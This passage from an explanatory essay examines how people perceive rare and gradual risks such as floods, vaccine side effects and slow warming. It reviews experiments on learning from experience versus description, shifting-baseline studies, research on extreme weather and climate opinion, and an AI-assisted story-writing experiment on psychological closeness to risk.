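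Sampling error was the main cause of the gap. People who could stop when they liked drew a median of only 20 times in total, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. But it was not the only cause, because when Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases in which the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases to analyse.

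The evidence for recency is weaker than Weber's account requires. In Haifa, Hertwig and his co-authors found that the average payoffs in the second half of each person's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59%. The meta-analysis confirmed this recency effect, but only in experiments where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, recent outcomes predicted choices no better than early ones. The learning rule should produce recency in both situations. Wulff and colleagues think people may instead stop sampling soon after they see something striking. The last few draws would then predict the choice even if people had not forgotten or discounted the earlier ones.

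This matters for natural hazards because people can't choose when to stop sampling the weather. Living with floods is therefore more like an experiment with a fixed number of draws, where no recency effect appeared. But a laboratory session lasts minutes, while floods may come decades apart, which gives people far more time to forget. The worked example shows what would follow if people learned by such a rule, but the sampling experiments do not establish that they do.

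Much of the data fits a simpler description, that people mostly chose whichever option had paid better on average in their own draws. They did so in 89% of cases when they had missed a possible outcome and in 66% when they had seen them all. Comparing two averages requires no idea of probability and gives rare events no special treatment. Researchers disagree about how people weight the frequencies they actually saw. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight and 14 found that they gave them too much. It is therefore safer to say that people often see too few rare events than that they disregard the ones they see.

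### Parents, doctors and the odds of a side effect

In Weber's vaccine example, parents who read the odds are more alarmed than doctors who have given the injections, which is the same pattern as in the rare-loss problem. Both cases seem to contradict her claim that experience raises concern more effectively than statistics do.

The rates Weber quotes show why a doctor might stay calm about vaccinating children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. If 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure, a doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has an 87% chance of having caused none. High fevers are less rare, at up to 1 in 1,000, so the same doctor might expect to have caused about two. Weber's statement that few doctors will have seen either side effect therefore seems too strong for fever, but she adds that thousands of uneventful injections would outweigh a single bad one.

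The apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "experience". When Weber says that experience raises concern, she means exposure to the harm itself, usually more than once. But for a rare harm, most people's experience consists of the harm not happening, so people who judge the risk from experience instead of statistics usually have no frightening memory to draw on. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that this is why South Koreans stay calm after more than three decades of North Korean missile tests. They also suggest that the same people reacted quickly to Covid-19 because they had come close to an epidemic of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015.

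In the experiments, people who read about a rare loss usually took it more seriously than people who learned about it from a few samples, so the results do not show that statistics fail to alarm people. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that the same may be true of second-hand smoke. By official estimates, it caused more than 7,300 deaths from lung cancer a year in the United States, where about 58 million people were exposed to it, or roughly 1 death a year for every 8,000 people exposed. Hardly anyone could learn of such a risk from experience, but descriptions of it may have made people readier to support restrictions on smoking. If the public is calm about global warming, learning about it from statistics cannot be the whole reason. Weber's other points, that the harm seems distant, abstract and familiar, must explain more of the calm.

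How people react to a described risk depends heavily on what the description includes. Hertwig and Wulff consider a parent deciding about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. A website hostile to vaccines may tell the parent only that 2 to 16 children in 10,000 have a seizure caused by fever after the injection. A balanced summary would add that measles kills 9 to 28 of every 10,000 unvaccinated people exposed to it, and at most 2 of every 10,000 vaccinated people. A parent who gives too much weight to every small probability would fear the vaccine after reading the website, but would fear both the vaccine and measles after reading the summary.

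The experiments also don't show that statistics reliably frighten people. Nobody in the card and button experiments reported feeling afraid, and a student who accepts a sure loss of 3 points to avoid a possible loss of 32 may just be doing arithmetic. The descriptions were short and complete, and people had no reason to doubt them. Weber herself notes that outside the laboratory people sometimes ignore small stated risks altogether, for example when they fail to buy subsidised flood insurance. Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The Future of Decisions From Experience* that researchers have simplified experience too, by reducing it to numbers that appear after a choice between two options. Neither parents nor doctors took part in these experiments, and the two groups differ in training and responsibility as well as in how they learned the odds.

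In *Climate Risk Communication*, Dutt and Gonzalez came a little closer to the subject of gradual hazards. They asked 87 people to choose between paying a carbon tax of $6 at once and risking a tax of $18 or $36 in 10 or 60 years. The chance of having to pay the later tax was either 20% or 80%. Some people read these terms, and others learned them by pressing buttons and waiting one second for each year of delay. Both groups took the risk more often when the later tax was unlikely, but the difference was larger among people who learned from experience. The size and timing of the later tax also affected the choices of those who read the terms, but not of those who pressed buttons. In this small experiment, description conveyed more about a future loss than experience did. Taking the risk was not necessarily careless, because people earned interest while they waited, and waiting was usually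 the better bet when the chance of the tax was 20%.

### A rare event is not a steady trend

In all these experiments the odds stayed fixed. Learning from experience was difficult because the important outcome seldom appeared, and a description helped because learners then knew about that outcome in advance. A steady trend has no rare outcome to miss, and everyone experiences it. It is difficult to learn because this year differs only slightly from years long past, and ordinary years also differ from one another. Hertwig and Wulff count rising yearly temperatures among the things people learn poorly from experience, because the change is small compared with these random variations.

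The learning rule also behaves differently when there is a trend. If conditions worsen by 0.1 every round and a is again 0.3, V soon falls by 0.1 a round too, staying about 0.33 behind each new outcome. The person's impression of the present is therefore nearly correct. Weber notes that this kind of updating is useful when circumstances change, and a person who gave equal weight to every past round would fall further behind each round. But conditions from 20 rounds ago make up less than a thousandth of V, so the person could adapt to each new level without noticing how much had changed in total.

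Global warming presents both problems, since it raises average temperatures and can make some disasters more likely. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe flood in each of many separate towns doubles from 1% to 2%. Over 20 years, 82% of the towns would have no flood at the old odds, and 67% would have none at the new odds. Most residents would see no flood either way, but a statistician with records from thousands of towns could easily detect the change. The card-deck results apply fairly well to disasters like these, and they suggest that reading about the new odds would make most people more cautious than living with them. The results offer much less guidance about the slow rise in temperature, because no deck in these studies gradually got worse.

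## Slow warming that stops being noticed

People may fail to notice slow warming because their sense of what is normal shifts with recent conditions, an effect called a shifting baseline. If each new summer changes what people regard as a normal summer, they may never accumulate the personal evidence that Weber expected would eventually alarm them.

The idea of shifting baseline syndrome comes from fisheries research in the 1990s, which found that younger fishers often took depleted stocks to be normal. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. In 55 of the 64 results that pointed clearly one way, older people held higher standards for the environment or perceived more change in it. The pattern was weaker for climate, where it appeared in 24 of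 31 clear results and another 11 results were unclear. The review counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance, and nearly all of the climate results came from farmers and others who work with natural resources.

These studies mostly concern differences between generations. A young fisher can't remember fish that disappeared before he was born. Weber's prediction depends more on whether people lose track of changes they have lived through.

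### Two billion posts

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) looked for an answer in Americans' Twitter posts. People tend to remark on weather that surprises them, so the number of posts about the weather is a rough measure of how unusual they find it. The researchers collected every post from March 2014 to November 2016 that was tagged with a location in the continental United States, about 2.18 billion posts from 12.8 million users. A program classified a post as about the weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and the researchers checked 6,000 of these classifications by hand.

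They then matched the number of weather posts in each county and week to the local temperature. They used the county's average temperature for the same week of the year in 1981–1990 as a baseline. They also calculated how far that week's temperature differed from the baseline in each of the previous 15 years.

Temperatures had changed by different amounts in different places and seasons, so the researchers could compare people who had the same weather but different recent histories. Suppose two counties both have a January week that is 3 degrees colder than it was in the 1980s. One has had similar cold every January for six years, while in the other it is new. If people judged the weather against what they remembered from decades ago, they should comment on it about equally in both counties. The researchers controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences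 between counties, seasonal patterns in each region, and nationwide changes from year to year.

In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 degrees colder than the old average prompted extra comment when such cold was new, but not after more than five years of it. Comment on unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, but that result is less certain because it comes from a smaller set of hot and humid weeks, and including dry heat made the estimates much less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

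### Less surprising or less unpleasant?

People might stop commenting on heat because they have adapted to it. After several hot summers, they may own an air conditioner or go out earlier in the day, so the heat troubles them less. Or they might find the heat as unpleasant as ever but have come to expect it, which Moore and colleagues call normalisation.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers looked at the mood of posts that contained no weather words. Two standard programs scored the posts for positive and negative language. Earlier work had found that people write more negatively in very hot and very cold weather, so if they had adapted, their mood should have recovered as their comments on the weather faded. The researchers found no sign of this. Unusually cold weeks in the cold part of the data, and unusually hot ones in the hot and humid part, still went with more negative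 posts after five to ten years of repeated exposure. Moore and colleagues therefore concluded that people had got used to the weather without adapting to it, and called this a "boiling frog" effect. (The story is false of real frogs, which will climb out of slowly heated water if they can.)

If this reading is right, bad experiences may not be enough to cause alarm. The Twitter users kept having at least mildly bad experiences, but a bad week that resembles those of recent years gives a person little reason to think anything has changed.

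The evidence on mood is weaker than the evidence on how much people comment. It depends on finding no recovery in mood, and the margins of error could hide a small one. People may also have protected their health or their work in ways that their language didn't reflect.

Mood may still adjust over longer periods. Young, Arthur and Williams (2025), in *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, analysed about 400,000 posts from 2021 that mentioned the weather. People in the north and south responded somewhat differently to the same temperature. The correlation between the two regions' responses rose from 0.78 to 0.93 when the researchers compared each day's temperature with the local average for the previous ten years and allowed for northerners' stronger language. This suggests that people's feelings about the weather depend partly on what is normal where they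 live. But the study compared places rather than years, so it doesn't show how quickly people adjust.

Money may help as well. MIT's *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods* reports that posts became about 25% more negative above 35 °C in lower-income countries, but about 8% more negative in better-off ones. Air conditioning and indoor work could explain the gap, although rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

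### How much of a trend is left to notice

The learning rule for rare losses can also show how much of a steady trend people could notice. Suppose the temperature rises by s degrees each year, and each year people's baseline closes a fraction a of the gap. If the gap this year is g, next year's gap will be:

(1 − a)g + s

The gap stops growing when next year's value equals this year's. Setting g = (1 − a)g + s gives g = s/a.

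If the temperature rises 0.02 degrees a year, or 2 degrees in a century, and a is 0.3, the gap settles at 0.02/0.3, or about 0.07 degrees.

| Year | Total rise since the start | Baseline when the year begins | Gap that people could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 0.07 |

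After the first decade or so, the gap hardly changes, because it depends on how fast the temperature is rising, not on how far it has risen. People in year 100 therefore have no more reason for surprise than people in year 20. Ordinary variation would also make this small gap hard to detect. If yearly temperatures vary around the trend with a standard deviation of half a degree, about 45% of years will be cooler than the baseline, even after a century of uninterrupted warming.

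This rule is only an illustration. Moore and colleagues fitted a different baseline to their data, a weighted average of temperatures from two to eight years earlier that doesn't use the fraction a. The two give similar answers because, under a steady trend, any weighted average of past temperatures lags the current temperature by the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the temperatures in it. In the illustration, that average age is 1/a, or 3.3 years. In the fitted baseline it must be between two and eight years, so a rise of 0.02 degrees a year would leave a gap of 0.04 to 0.16 degrees.

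Moore and colleagues applied their fitted baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100 under very high emissions. The simulated warming was very large compared with the 1981–2010 average but only slightly above zero compared with the shifting baseline, and on average 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected. The projection assumes that people will still adjust as quickly in 2090 as Twitter users did around 2015. The researchers warn that temperatures would by then exceed anything in their data, and that people may react differently once heat exceeds what their bodies can tolerate.

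Other evidence suggests a longer memory. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared written records of wet and dry years in northern China between 1470 and 1900 with tree-ring evidence. The two agreed best when the researchers judged each year in the tree-ring series against a moving window of roughly 20 to 40 years, which suggests that the people who kept the records had a baseline about a generation long. However, the window improved the correlation by at most about 20%, from a starting value of only 0.19. People may also remember droughts and floods longer than they remember a warm week. But even a baseline that weighted the last 33 years equally would lag by only 0.34 degrees in the example, after a total rise of 2 degrees.

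### What the posts leave out

People post what they think is worth telling others. A woman who posts about her first snowless January may notice the fifth just as clearly but see no point in mentioning it. The number of posts is therefore closer to a measure of attention than of worry, and it doesn't show whether people believe the climate has changed.

In Route Fifty's *Why Americans Might Never Notice Climate Change's Hotter Weather* (2019), the sociologist Aaron McCright objects that Moore and colleagues did not account for how long people had lived in an area. If many residents of a county arrived within the last five years, residents will seem to forget the county's earlier weather quickly, even if none of them has forgotten anything.

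McCright also points out that heavy news coverage of a cold spell can prompt people to post about it. In a sample Moore and colleagues inspected, media organisations wrote less than 5% of the posts, so they can't have produced the whole pattern themselves. But the researchers accept that news coverage may influence what other people post. If editors lose interest in a fifth hot summer, their readers may post less about it even if they haven't got used to the heat.

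Twitter users are not typical Americans. Fewer than 1% of posts carry a location tag, and the users who share their location differ from other Twitter users. Programs that count words often miss sarcasm, so they may count a complaint about "great" weather in a downpour as praise.

Many people say the weather has got worse when researchers ask them directly. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) reports a survey of 1,605 American adults in late 2022, in which 56% thought excessive daytime heat across the country had been worse that year than in previous years and 7% thought it had been better. The majority was right, as that summer was the third hottest on record for the contiguous United States. But people may have known this from the news, and a comparison with "previous years" doesn't require a long memory. Ed Maibach, who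 studies climate communication, told Stone (2025), in *2024 was the hottest year ever*, that people do notice changes in their local weather if they have lived there long enough. Some residents may therefore still sense the long-term change even after they stop remarking on each warm week.

Hyde and Albarracín focused mainly on record-breaking days, when a place is hotter than it has ever been on that date. People can't feel that a day has broken a record, so they have to be told by someone who has compared it with decades of measurements. That comparison gives them a fixed baseline, which their own experience does not. People in counties with more record days were more likely to say that heat had got worse across the country, even after the researchers controlled for temperature. The effect was small. An average year's exposure of 7.2 record days shifted answers by about 0.06 on a five-point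 scale, and the researchers found no significant effect on belief in climate change.

In a first test of whether their baseline is connected with belief, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across counties was related to how recent temperatures compared with the shifting baseline, even after they allowed for the total warming since the 1980s. A comparison of counties can't establish a cause, but it suggests that the baseline may affect people's beliefs as well as what they post.

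### A lake that freezes or does not

A chart can show changes that people forget, because it puts the winters of 1940 and 2020 side by side, but some charts of the same trend make a stronger impression than others. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, learned from older residents and newspaper archives that people used to skate on the local lake far more often, and that many missed it. The town had no dramatic floods or fires, but people could easily see that the lake no longer froze.

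*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this kind of record makes a gradual change easier to see. In the main experiments, 799 participants learned about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over about 80 years (continuous data), while others saw a chart showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter (binary data). The researchers generated the two data sets to have equally strong trends.

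People who saw the lake chart rated climate change's effect on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperature graph, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real records from lakes in the northern hemisphere, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Overall, the two groups' averages differed by 0.4 of a standard deviation (d = 0.40). If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the charts had worked equally well. The lake group also thought that the town's temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperatures.

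The researchers used computational modelling and a follow-up experiment with 398 people to investigate why. They suspected that the lake chart makes a gradual change look sudden. Suppose, for example, that a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below zero. Over 80 years, the trend in that temperature rises steadily from −1.5 to 1.5 degrees, and individual winters vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The chance that the lake will freeze falls from 93% to 50% halfway through and to 7% at the end, never dropping by more than about 1.5 percentage points in a year. But the early part of the chart is almost solidly frozen and the late part almost solidly unfrozen, so a viewer may look for a sudden switch between them.

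In the follow-up, 73% of people who saw the lake chart reported a point where the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on when it happened. In both groups, people who saw such a point gave higher ratings for the effect of climate change. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who already think the change was large may be more likely to report such a point. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the project, acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also play a part. A frozen lake calls skating to mind in a way that a temperature graph does not, even though both groups had read about the tradition.

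### Correction or illusion?

Rachit Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, told the environmental news site Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people", and both charts do represent the same amount of warming. But accurate data can still give a false impression. Anyone who concludes from the lake chart that the climate suddenly changed in 1985 is mistaken, and might look for a sudden cause or assume that the change is over. More than half of the people who saw the temperature graph also reported a break, but the mistake was more common among those who saw the lake chart.

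It is harder to say whether the lake chart also corrected an underestimate, because nobody knows the right rating, from 1 to 10, for how much climate change has affected a fictional town. The case for the lake chart is strongest when the question is about consequences. Skaters need ice, and a winter half a degree too warm is as useless to them as one that is 3 degrees too warm. The lake chart shows directly what the town has lost, which someone looking at the temperature graph could easily miss. The temperature graph is better for judging how quickly the climate is warming.

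People may not underestimate the warming itself. Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes?*, asked 315 people in the United Kingdom how much the average global temperature had changed since 1850. The average answer was a rise of 6.8 degrees, but the true figure is a little over 1 degree. The answer scale ran from −20 to 20, which may have encouraged large guesses, but only 17% of people chose 0, 1 or 2 degrees. People can exaggerate the number of degrees and still underestimate the damage each degree does. Dawson and colleagues point out that someone who thinks the world has already warmed by 7 degrees may not be troubled by a forecast of another 2.5.

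The "warming stripes" are a popular graphic that shows each year as a coloured bar, from blue for cool years to red for warm ones. In Technology Networks' *People better understand climate change when shown stark binary data*, Dubey suggests that the lake experiments help explain the appeal of the stripes, because the stripes make continuous data look more binary. They only partly resemble binary data, since they use many shades and don't mark a threshold that matters in people's lives.

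People who saw the stripes for the first time gave higher estimates of past warming than people who had never seen them (7.5 degrees against 5.9), which made their answers less accurate. But across the whole sample, the stripes had no detectable effect on how dangerous people thought climate change was or how afraid they felt. People who saw the stripes were slightly less willing to change their behaviour than people who saw no graphic (5.7 against 6.2 out of 10), though the difference could well be due to chance. Liu and her colleagues did not test whether the lake chart made anyone more worried or more willing to act.

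## Whether real or simulated experience brings alarm: extreme weather and imagined futures

Weber called the public's calm about global warming "ultimately self-corrective", because she expected personal experience to alarm people eventually, though perhaps too late. She suggested that, in the meantime, simulations could show people what warming would do to their homes and other places they value.

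Later research gives only limited support to both ideas. Living through extreme weather usually has at most a small, short-lived effect on what people think about climate change. Writing a story about one's own future can make a risk feel closer, but it changes opinions about policy less reliably.

### Storms, heatwaves and opinion

Extreme weather can correct this lack of alarm only if people notice that it is unusual, connect it with climate change, become more worried, and stay worried long enough to act. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on how experience of weather relates to climate opinion and found that the results depended on how researchers measured experience. In 27 of the 32 papers that asked people what weather they had experienced, those who reported more warming or extreme weather were more concerned about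 climate change or more likely to believe in it.

Papers that used weather records had mixed results. Some found more concern after unusually warm days or months, but the effect was small and soon faded. Most found little or no connection between rainfall and opinion, and the few that followed opinions over time generally found little effect of temperature either. Part of the difference arises because people's beliefs affect what they report. Howe and colleagues explain that people who already worry about global warming are more likely to think they have experienced it. But people's reports also reflect the actual weather. Oklahoma residents, for instance, could tell when a season had been unusually warm or wet, despite some political bias in their answers.

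Surveying the same people before and after a disaster avoids some of these problems. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in September 2024. Researchers had surveyed 1,155 Americans a month earlier, including some in areas the storm later hit, and surveyed them again immediately afterwards. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), people's views on climate change, their concern about extreme weather and their intention to vote for politicians who favoured stricter climate policy stayed the same on average, though some individuals may have changed their minds.

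The result can also depend on what researchers count as extreme. In *How to Prove Anything with the Weather*, Quoß and Rudolph (2026) describe at least 280 plausible measures. One researcher might count days above 30 °C, and another the hottest 5% of days for the place and season. Quoß and Rudolph applied 34 measures from earlier research to the same panel of almost 3,000 Swiss residents, who had answered surveys in early 2018 and late 2019, with two record-breaking summers in between. Exposure had no significant effect on support for stricter climate policy under 31 of the measures, seemed to increase support under two, and seemed to reduce it under one. Even if exposure had no effect, about two of 34 tests would probably look significant by chance.

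A researcher who had chosen only one measure could therefore have reported any of these results, and Quoß and Rudolph suspect that journals more readily publish the positive ones. They also found that people with more exposure did not perceive the weather as more extreme than people with less did. Such comparisons can miss an effect if news of a heatwave alarms the whole country, because people in the hottest places may then be no more worried than everyone else.

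Where researchers do find an effect, it tends to fade. *In the Eye of the Storm* draws on a survey that was under way when Hurricane Ian struck in autumn 2022. Exposure to the hurricane increased belief in human-caused climate change and support for action among supporters of both parties, but both effects faded within six months. In *Come Rain or Shine*, Sansone (2026) found that extreme heat in the United Kingdom raised concern about the climate by about 3%, but the increase disappeared within two or three months. Repeated exposure over several years lowered concern. People may have got used to the heat, as the American Twitter users seemed to.

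Weber's rule for learning from experience predicts that alarm will fade. Suppose a flood raises a town's alarm and the increase then halves every two months. After a year only 1/64 of it is left, so even with a flood every year, almost no alarm would carry over from one flood to the next. Disasters would have to come much more often, or be much worse, before alarm could build up. The findings on fading therefore fit her theory of learning better than they fit her prediction that the problem will correct itself.

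Governments may not respond in any case. In *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, the political scientist Sam Rowan told Grossmann (2023) that he had found temperature shocks and natural disasters do not seem to lead to climate policy reforms at any level of government.

### Why it matters what people blame

Weber qualified her prediction in a footnote, saying that a hurricane or a coastal flood would change how people judge global warming only if they believed that warming had helped to cause it. That link is harder to learn than the link between a food and an illness, because nobody can feel carbon dioxide making a flood more likely. A family whose cellar floods may become afraid of heavy rain, buy a pump or blame the council for blocked drains, without becoming more worried about the climate. To connect the flood to warming, they need an explanation from someone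 who has compared many floods, so even first-hand experience of climate change depends partly on description.

In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna and colleagues (2025) examined people's exposure to extreme weather separately from whether they attributed it to climate change. They asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how much they thought climate change had increased the impact of floods, heatwaves and four other kinds of event in their country, and how strongly they supported five policies, such as higher taxes on fossil fuels and better public transport. To measure exposure, they estimated the share of each country's population that faced each of seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year over the past few decades.

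People who blamed climate change more for these events supported the policies more. For five of the seven kinds of weather, exposure did not predict support. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but neither link was significant once the researchers accounted for each country's land area and level of belief in climate change.

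This comparison favoured attribution over exposure. The researchers knew what each person believed but not what weather they had experienced, so a farmer who had lost a crop to drought got the same exposure score as an office worker in the same country who had barely noticed it. Almost every country had also had widespread heatwaves and heavy rain, so exposure to these differed little between countries. Cologna and colleagues also acknowledge that people who already support climate policy may be more likely to blame climate change for a storm.

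How attribution affected the link between exposure and support for the policies varied by hazard. For heatwaves and tropical cyclones, the link was strongest among people who blamed climate change. For floods, droughts and wildfires, exposure went with greater support mainly among people who saw little connection with climate change. Those who saw a strong connection already supported the policies, whatever their country's exposure.

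In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026) measured exposure more locally and looked at what people did as well as what they said. They gave 1,451 Americans a series of choices between a larger bonus for themselves and lower carbon emissions. Boxes hid the amounts until the participant moved a mouse over them, so the researchers could time how long each person looked at money and at carbon. They carried out one of each person's choices, paying the bonus and retiring real emission certificates.

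Participants whose county had recorded extreme weather in the previous 30 days paid no more attention to emissions than other participants did. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather paid more attention and made more climate-friendly choices, even after the researchers controlled for political party. Democrats reported experiencing more extreme weather than Republicans did, although official records showed recent extreme weather in the counties of 43.4% of Democrats and 48.2% of Republicans. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust studies that rely only on what people remember.

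Wyss and colleagues did not try to change what people blamed, so the study doesn't show that doing so would change their choices. But a lack of attribution may help explain why even a deadly storm can leave opinion unchanged. Sofiia Skipor, one of the researchers who studied Hurricane Helene, points out in the University of Gothenburg's account that news coverage after the storm focused mainly on how politicians and institutions had handled the crisis, and much less on climate change.

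### Worry has risen, but perhaps not because of the weather

In March 2026, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, up from 25% in 2011, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. This rise may be the correction that Weber expected, but it could also come from other changes over the same years, such as those in party politics, news coverage and the replacement of older adults by younger ones.

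Experience is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the two parties have moved in opposite directions. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal. Since then the average has risen to 69% among Democrats and fallen to 11% among Republicans, with a low of 6% in 2026. Supporters of the two parties live in somewhat different places, but their weather can hardly have differed enough to make one group more worried and the other less.

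Weather may still have some influence. Gallup found that large majorities reported an unusually warm winter in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and each time the share who worried a great deal was at least five percentage points higher than the year before. Three winters is a small sample, though, and Donald Trump took office during the last one, which could also have affected worry. People also interpret warm and cold weather differently. In 2026, 68% of those who had noticed a warmer winter blamed human-caused climate change, compared with 45% of those who had noticed a colder one.

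Another long-running survey shows that worry can fall while warming continues. In September 2021, 35% of Americans were "very worried" about global warming and 55% thought it was already harming people in the country, the journalist Sharon Zhang reported. By April 2026 these shares had fallen to 29% and 47%, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a report by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. The share who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month had also dropped, from a peak of 57% to 39%.

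News may have more to do with these changes than the weather does, and it can also raise concern among people who were nowhere near a disaster. *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* used 12 waves of European opinion surveys, weather data and coverage from 2,481 media outlets, and concluded that some of extreme weather's effect on concern comes through news. People who become worried this way are responding to someone else's description of an event rather than to the personal experience that Weber thought would teach them.

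### Writing one's own future

People can experience a simulation without waiting for a disaster, and they can know from the start what caused the simulated event. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives as if a particular future had arrived. They wanted to increase psychological closeness, or how near a risk feels to one's own life in time, place, people affected and likelihood.

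The participant first answers questions about their circumstances. One AI agent uses the answers to write an opening, a second predicts how the event would affect the participant, and a third turns the predictions into a plot. The participant then continues the story. Whenever they pause, a fourth agent suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. Early testers disliked being told what they felt, so the researchers instructed this agent to leave thoughts and emotions to the writer. Participants accepted only about 17% of its suggestions. The AI mostly supplied physical details such as streets and kitchens, and the participants supplied words such as "worried" and "panic".

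The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about science funding. The writing group spent about six minutes on a story about a 14-month wait for a specialist, caused by cuts to the grants that train such doctors. The second experiment, with 894 adults, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to write the story or to one of two control groups.

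One control group read an expert-written story on the same topic. In the first experiment, the story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and in the second, it was about the everyday consequences of a satellite attack. Comparing the system with these stories shows whether it does better than ordinary persuasive writing. The other control group used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. This comparison shows whether people answer differently merely because they enjoyed writing with an AI.

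The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored than each control group, in standard deviations:

| Topic and outcome | Compared with expert story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding, policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack, closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack, policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

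On the same assumption as for the lake charts, a randomly chosen writer would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time. For policy attitudes, the figures are about 55% for science funding and 65% for satellites.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that closeness changes attitudes more when people have not yet made up their minds. Compared with satellite security, science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and political ideology explained more of people's opinions about it. Among people who knew little about science funding, the system shifted attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert story, and it made almost no difference among the rest. But the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. The first had two questions about attitudes, one of which was how much American science had benefited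 the participant. The second had seven, including whether the participant would vote against a candidate who cut funding for satellite security.

### Did closeness change people's minds?

The researchers also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the change in attitudes came about through closeness. They multiplied the system's effect on closeness by the link between closeness and attitudes. For science funding compared with unrelated writing, the product is roughly 0.80 × 0.41, or 0.33.

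Random assignment gives good grounds for treating the first number as an effect of the system. The second number is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned participants to feel more or less close to the issue. People who already support science funding may say it feels relevant because they support it, and those grateful for an enjoyable task may answer both consecutive sets of questions more favourably. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculate that a hidden influence of this kind would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole result, but they do not claim to have shown a cause.

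The other results give further reason for doubt. The writing task raised support for science funding by only 0.10 compared with unrelated writing. If closeness contributed 0.33, something else about the task must have reduced support by 0.23, possibly because some participants, as they reported, became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about funding as a policy. The expert stories are harder to explain. People can evidently feel closer to an issue without changing their minds about what to do, since the stories raised closeness by about 0.44 and 0.52 compared with unrelated writing (subtracting one column of the table from the other) but changed attitudes by only −0.06 and 0.13.

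The experiments are also an incomplete test of Weber's suggestion. The closeness questions measured whether people could imagine the effects and felt the issue was relevant to them, not whether they were afraid. The researchers measured responses straight after the task, so the effect might fade as quickly as a hurricane's does. They also tested the system as a whole, so it is unclear whether the personal details, the opening scene or the act of writing produced most of the effect. The larger change in attitudes was about a sudden attack, not a gradual hazard. Neither topic was an AI harm, though an AI helped to write the stories.

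### Informing people or frightening them

Anyone who uses such a method to alarm people must answer the objection that raising fear on purpose is manipulation. In the electric-shock experiments, people who imagined a painful outcome paid little attention to how likely it was. A designer who makes a disaster vivid may therefore change people's minds by weakening their judgment. The designer also chooses which future people imagine. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that someone could use their system to make an invented risk feel personal, hide its purpose and steer the story strongly.

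A defender can reply that an accurate simulation gives people information they would otherwise lack. Many participants in the satellite experiment said it had shown them how much they depended on satellites, often for paying by card or phone. People who have never thought about this are calm only because they don't know what an attack would do. The researchers also told participants about the general scenario beforehand, and participants wrote much of the story themselves. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this active role makes manipulation less likely than passively reading AI-written text does, but not that it removes the danger.

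The reply works only if the simulation is accurate about likelihood as well as consequences. A story can correctly describe a day without satellites and still lead the writer to greatly overestimate how often such attacks will happen. Higher scores for closeness or policy support do not show whether people understood the risk better. Some participants doubted the details they were given, such as the 14-month wait, and one story included a phone call to an aunt who had died. Stating the odds beside the story would make the method more honest, but it might not make people's fear match the risk, because the people who put a price on the shock also knew the odds.

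## Whether one worry crowds out another: Argentine farmers and the pandemic

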